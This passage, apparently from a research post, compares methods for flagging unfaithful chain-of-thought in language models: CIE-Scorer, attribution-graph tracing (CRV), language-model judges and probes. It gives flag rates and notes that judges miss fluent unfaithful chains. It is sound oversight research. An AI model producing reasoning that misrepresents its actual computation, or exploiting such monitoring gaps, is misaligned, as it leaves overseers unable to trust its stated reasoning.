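A CIE-Scorer score can flag a chain as suspicious, but it doesn't show what the model did instead. The matching between sentences might suggest where to look, but the vectors it compares are unlabeled. CRV is a little more helpful because researchers can trace its measurements back to particular features, as in the multiplication example. With either method, someone still has to trace the computation to find out whether the flag was right.

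Letting software pick the cases and people trace them seems sensible, provided the flagged cases contain unfaithful reasoning much more often than a random sample would. For arithmetic, about 29% of the steps CRV flags are wrong, averaged over thresholds, compared with 1.2% of all steps. That would save people reading the graphs a great deal of time. For GSM8K the figures are 14% and 6.6%, so flagging only about doubles the number of mistakes found per graph. There are no comparable figures for unfaithfulness based on reliable labels.

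Software can pick the cases without using graphs. The Meta researchers say CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation than methods that use only outputs or activations, and they don't propose it as a practical verifier. A language-model judge or a probe takes less computation, and on most FaithCoT-Bench datasets the judge does about as well as CIE-Scorer or better. Attribution graphs seem more valuable for explaining cases that have already been flagged.

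A judge will miss unfaithful chains that read well, which may be the most misleading ones. The judge's F1 was only 42 to 55 on chains from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, though partly because Gemini had fewer unfaithful chains to find. Investigators should therefore also trace a random sample of unflagged chains to estimate roughly how many cases the software misses. The sample might also reveal a kind of unfaithfulness that no one had labeled.
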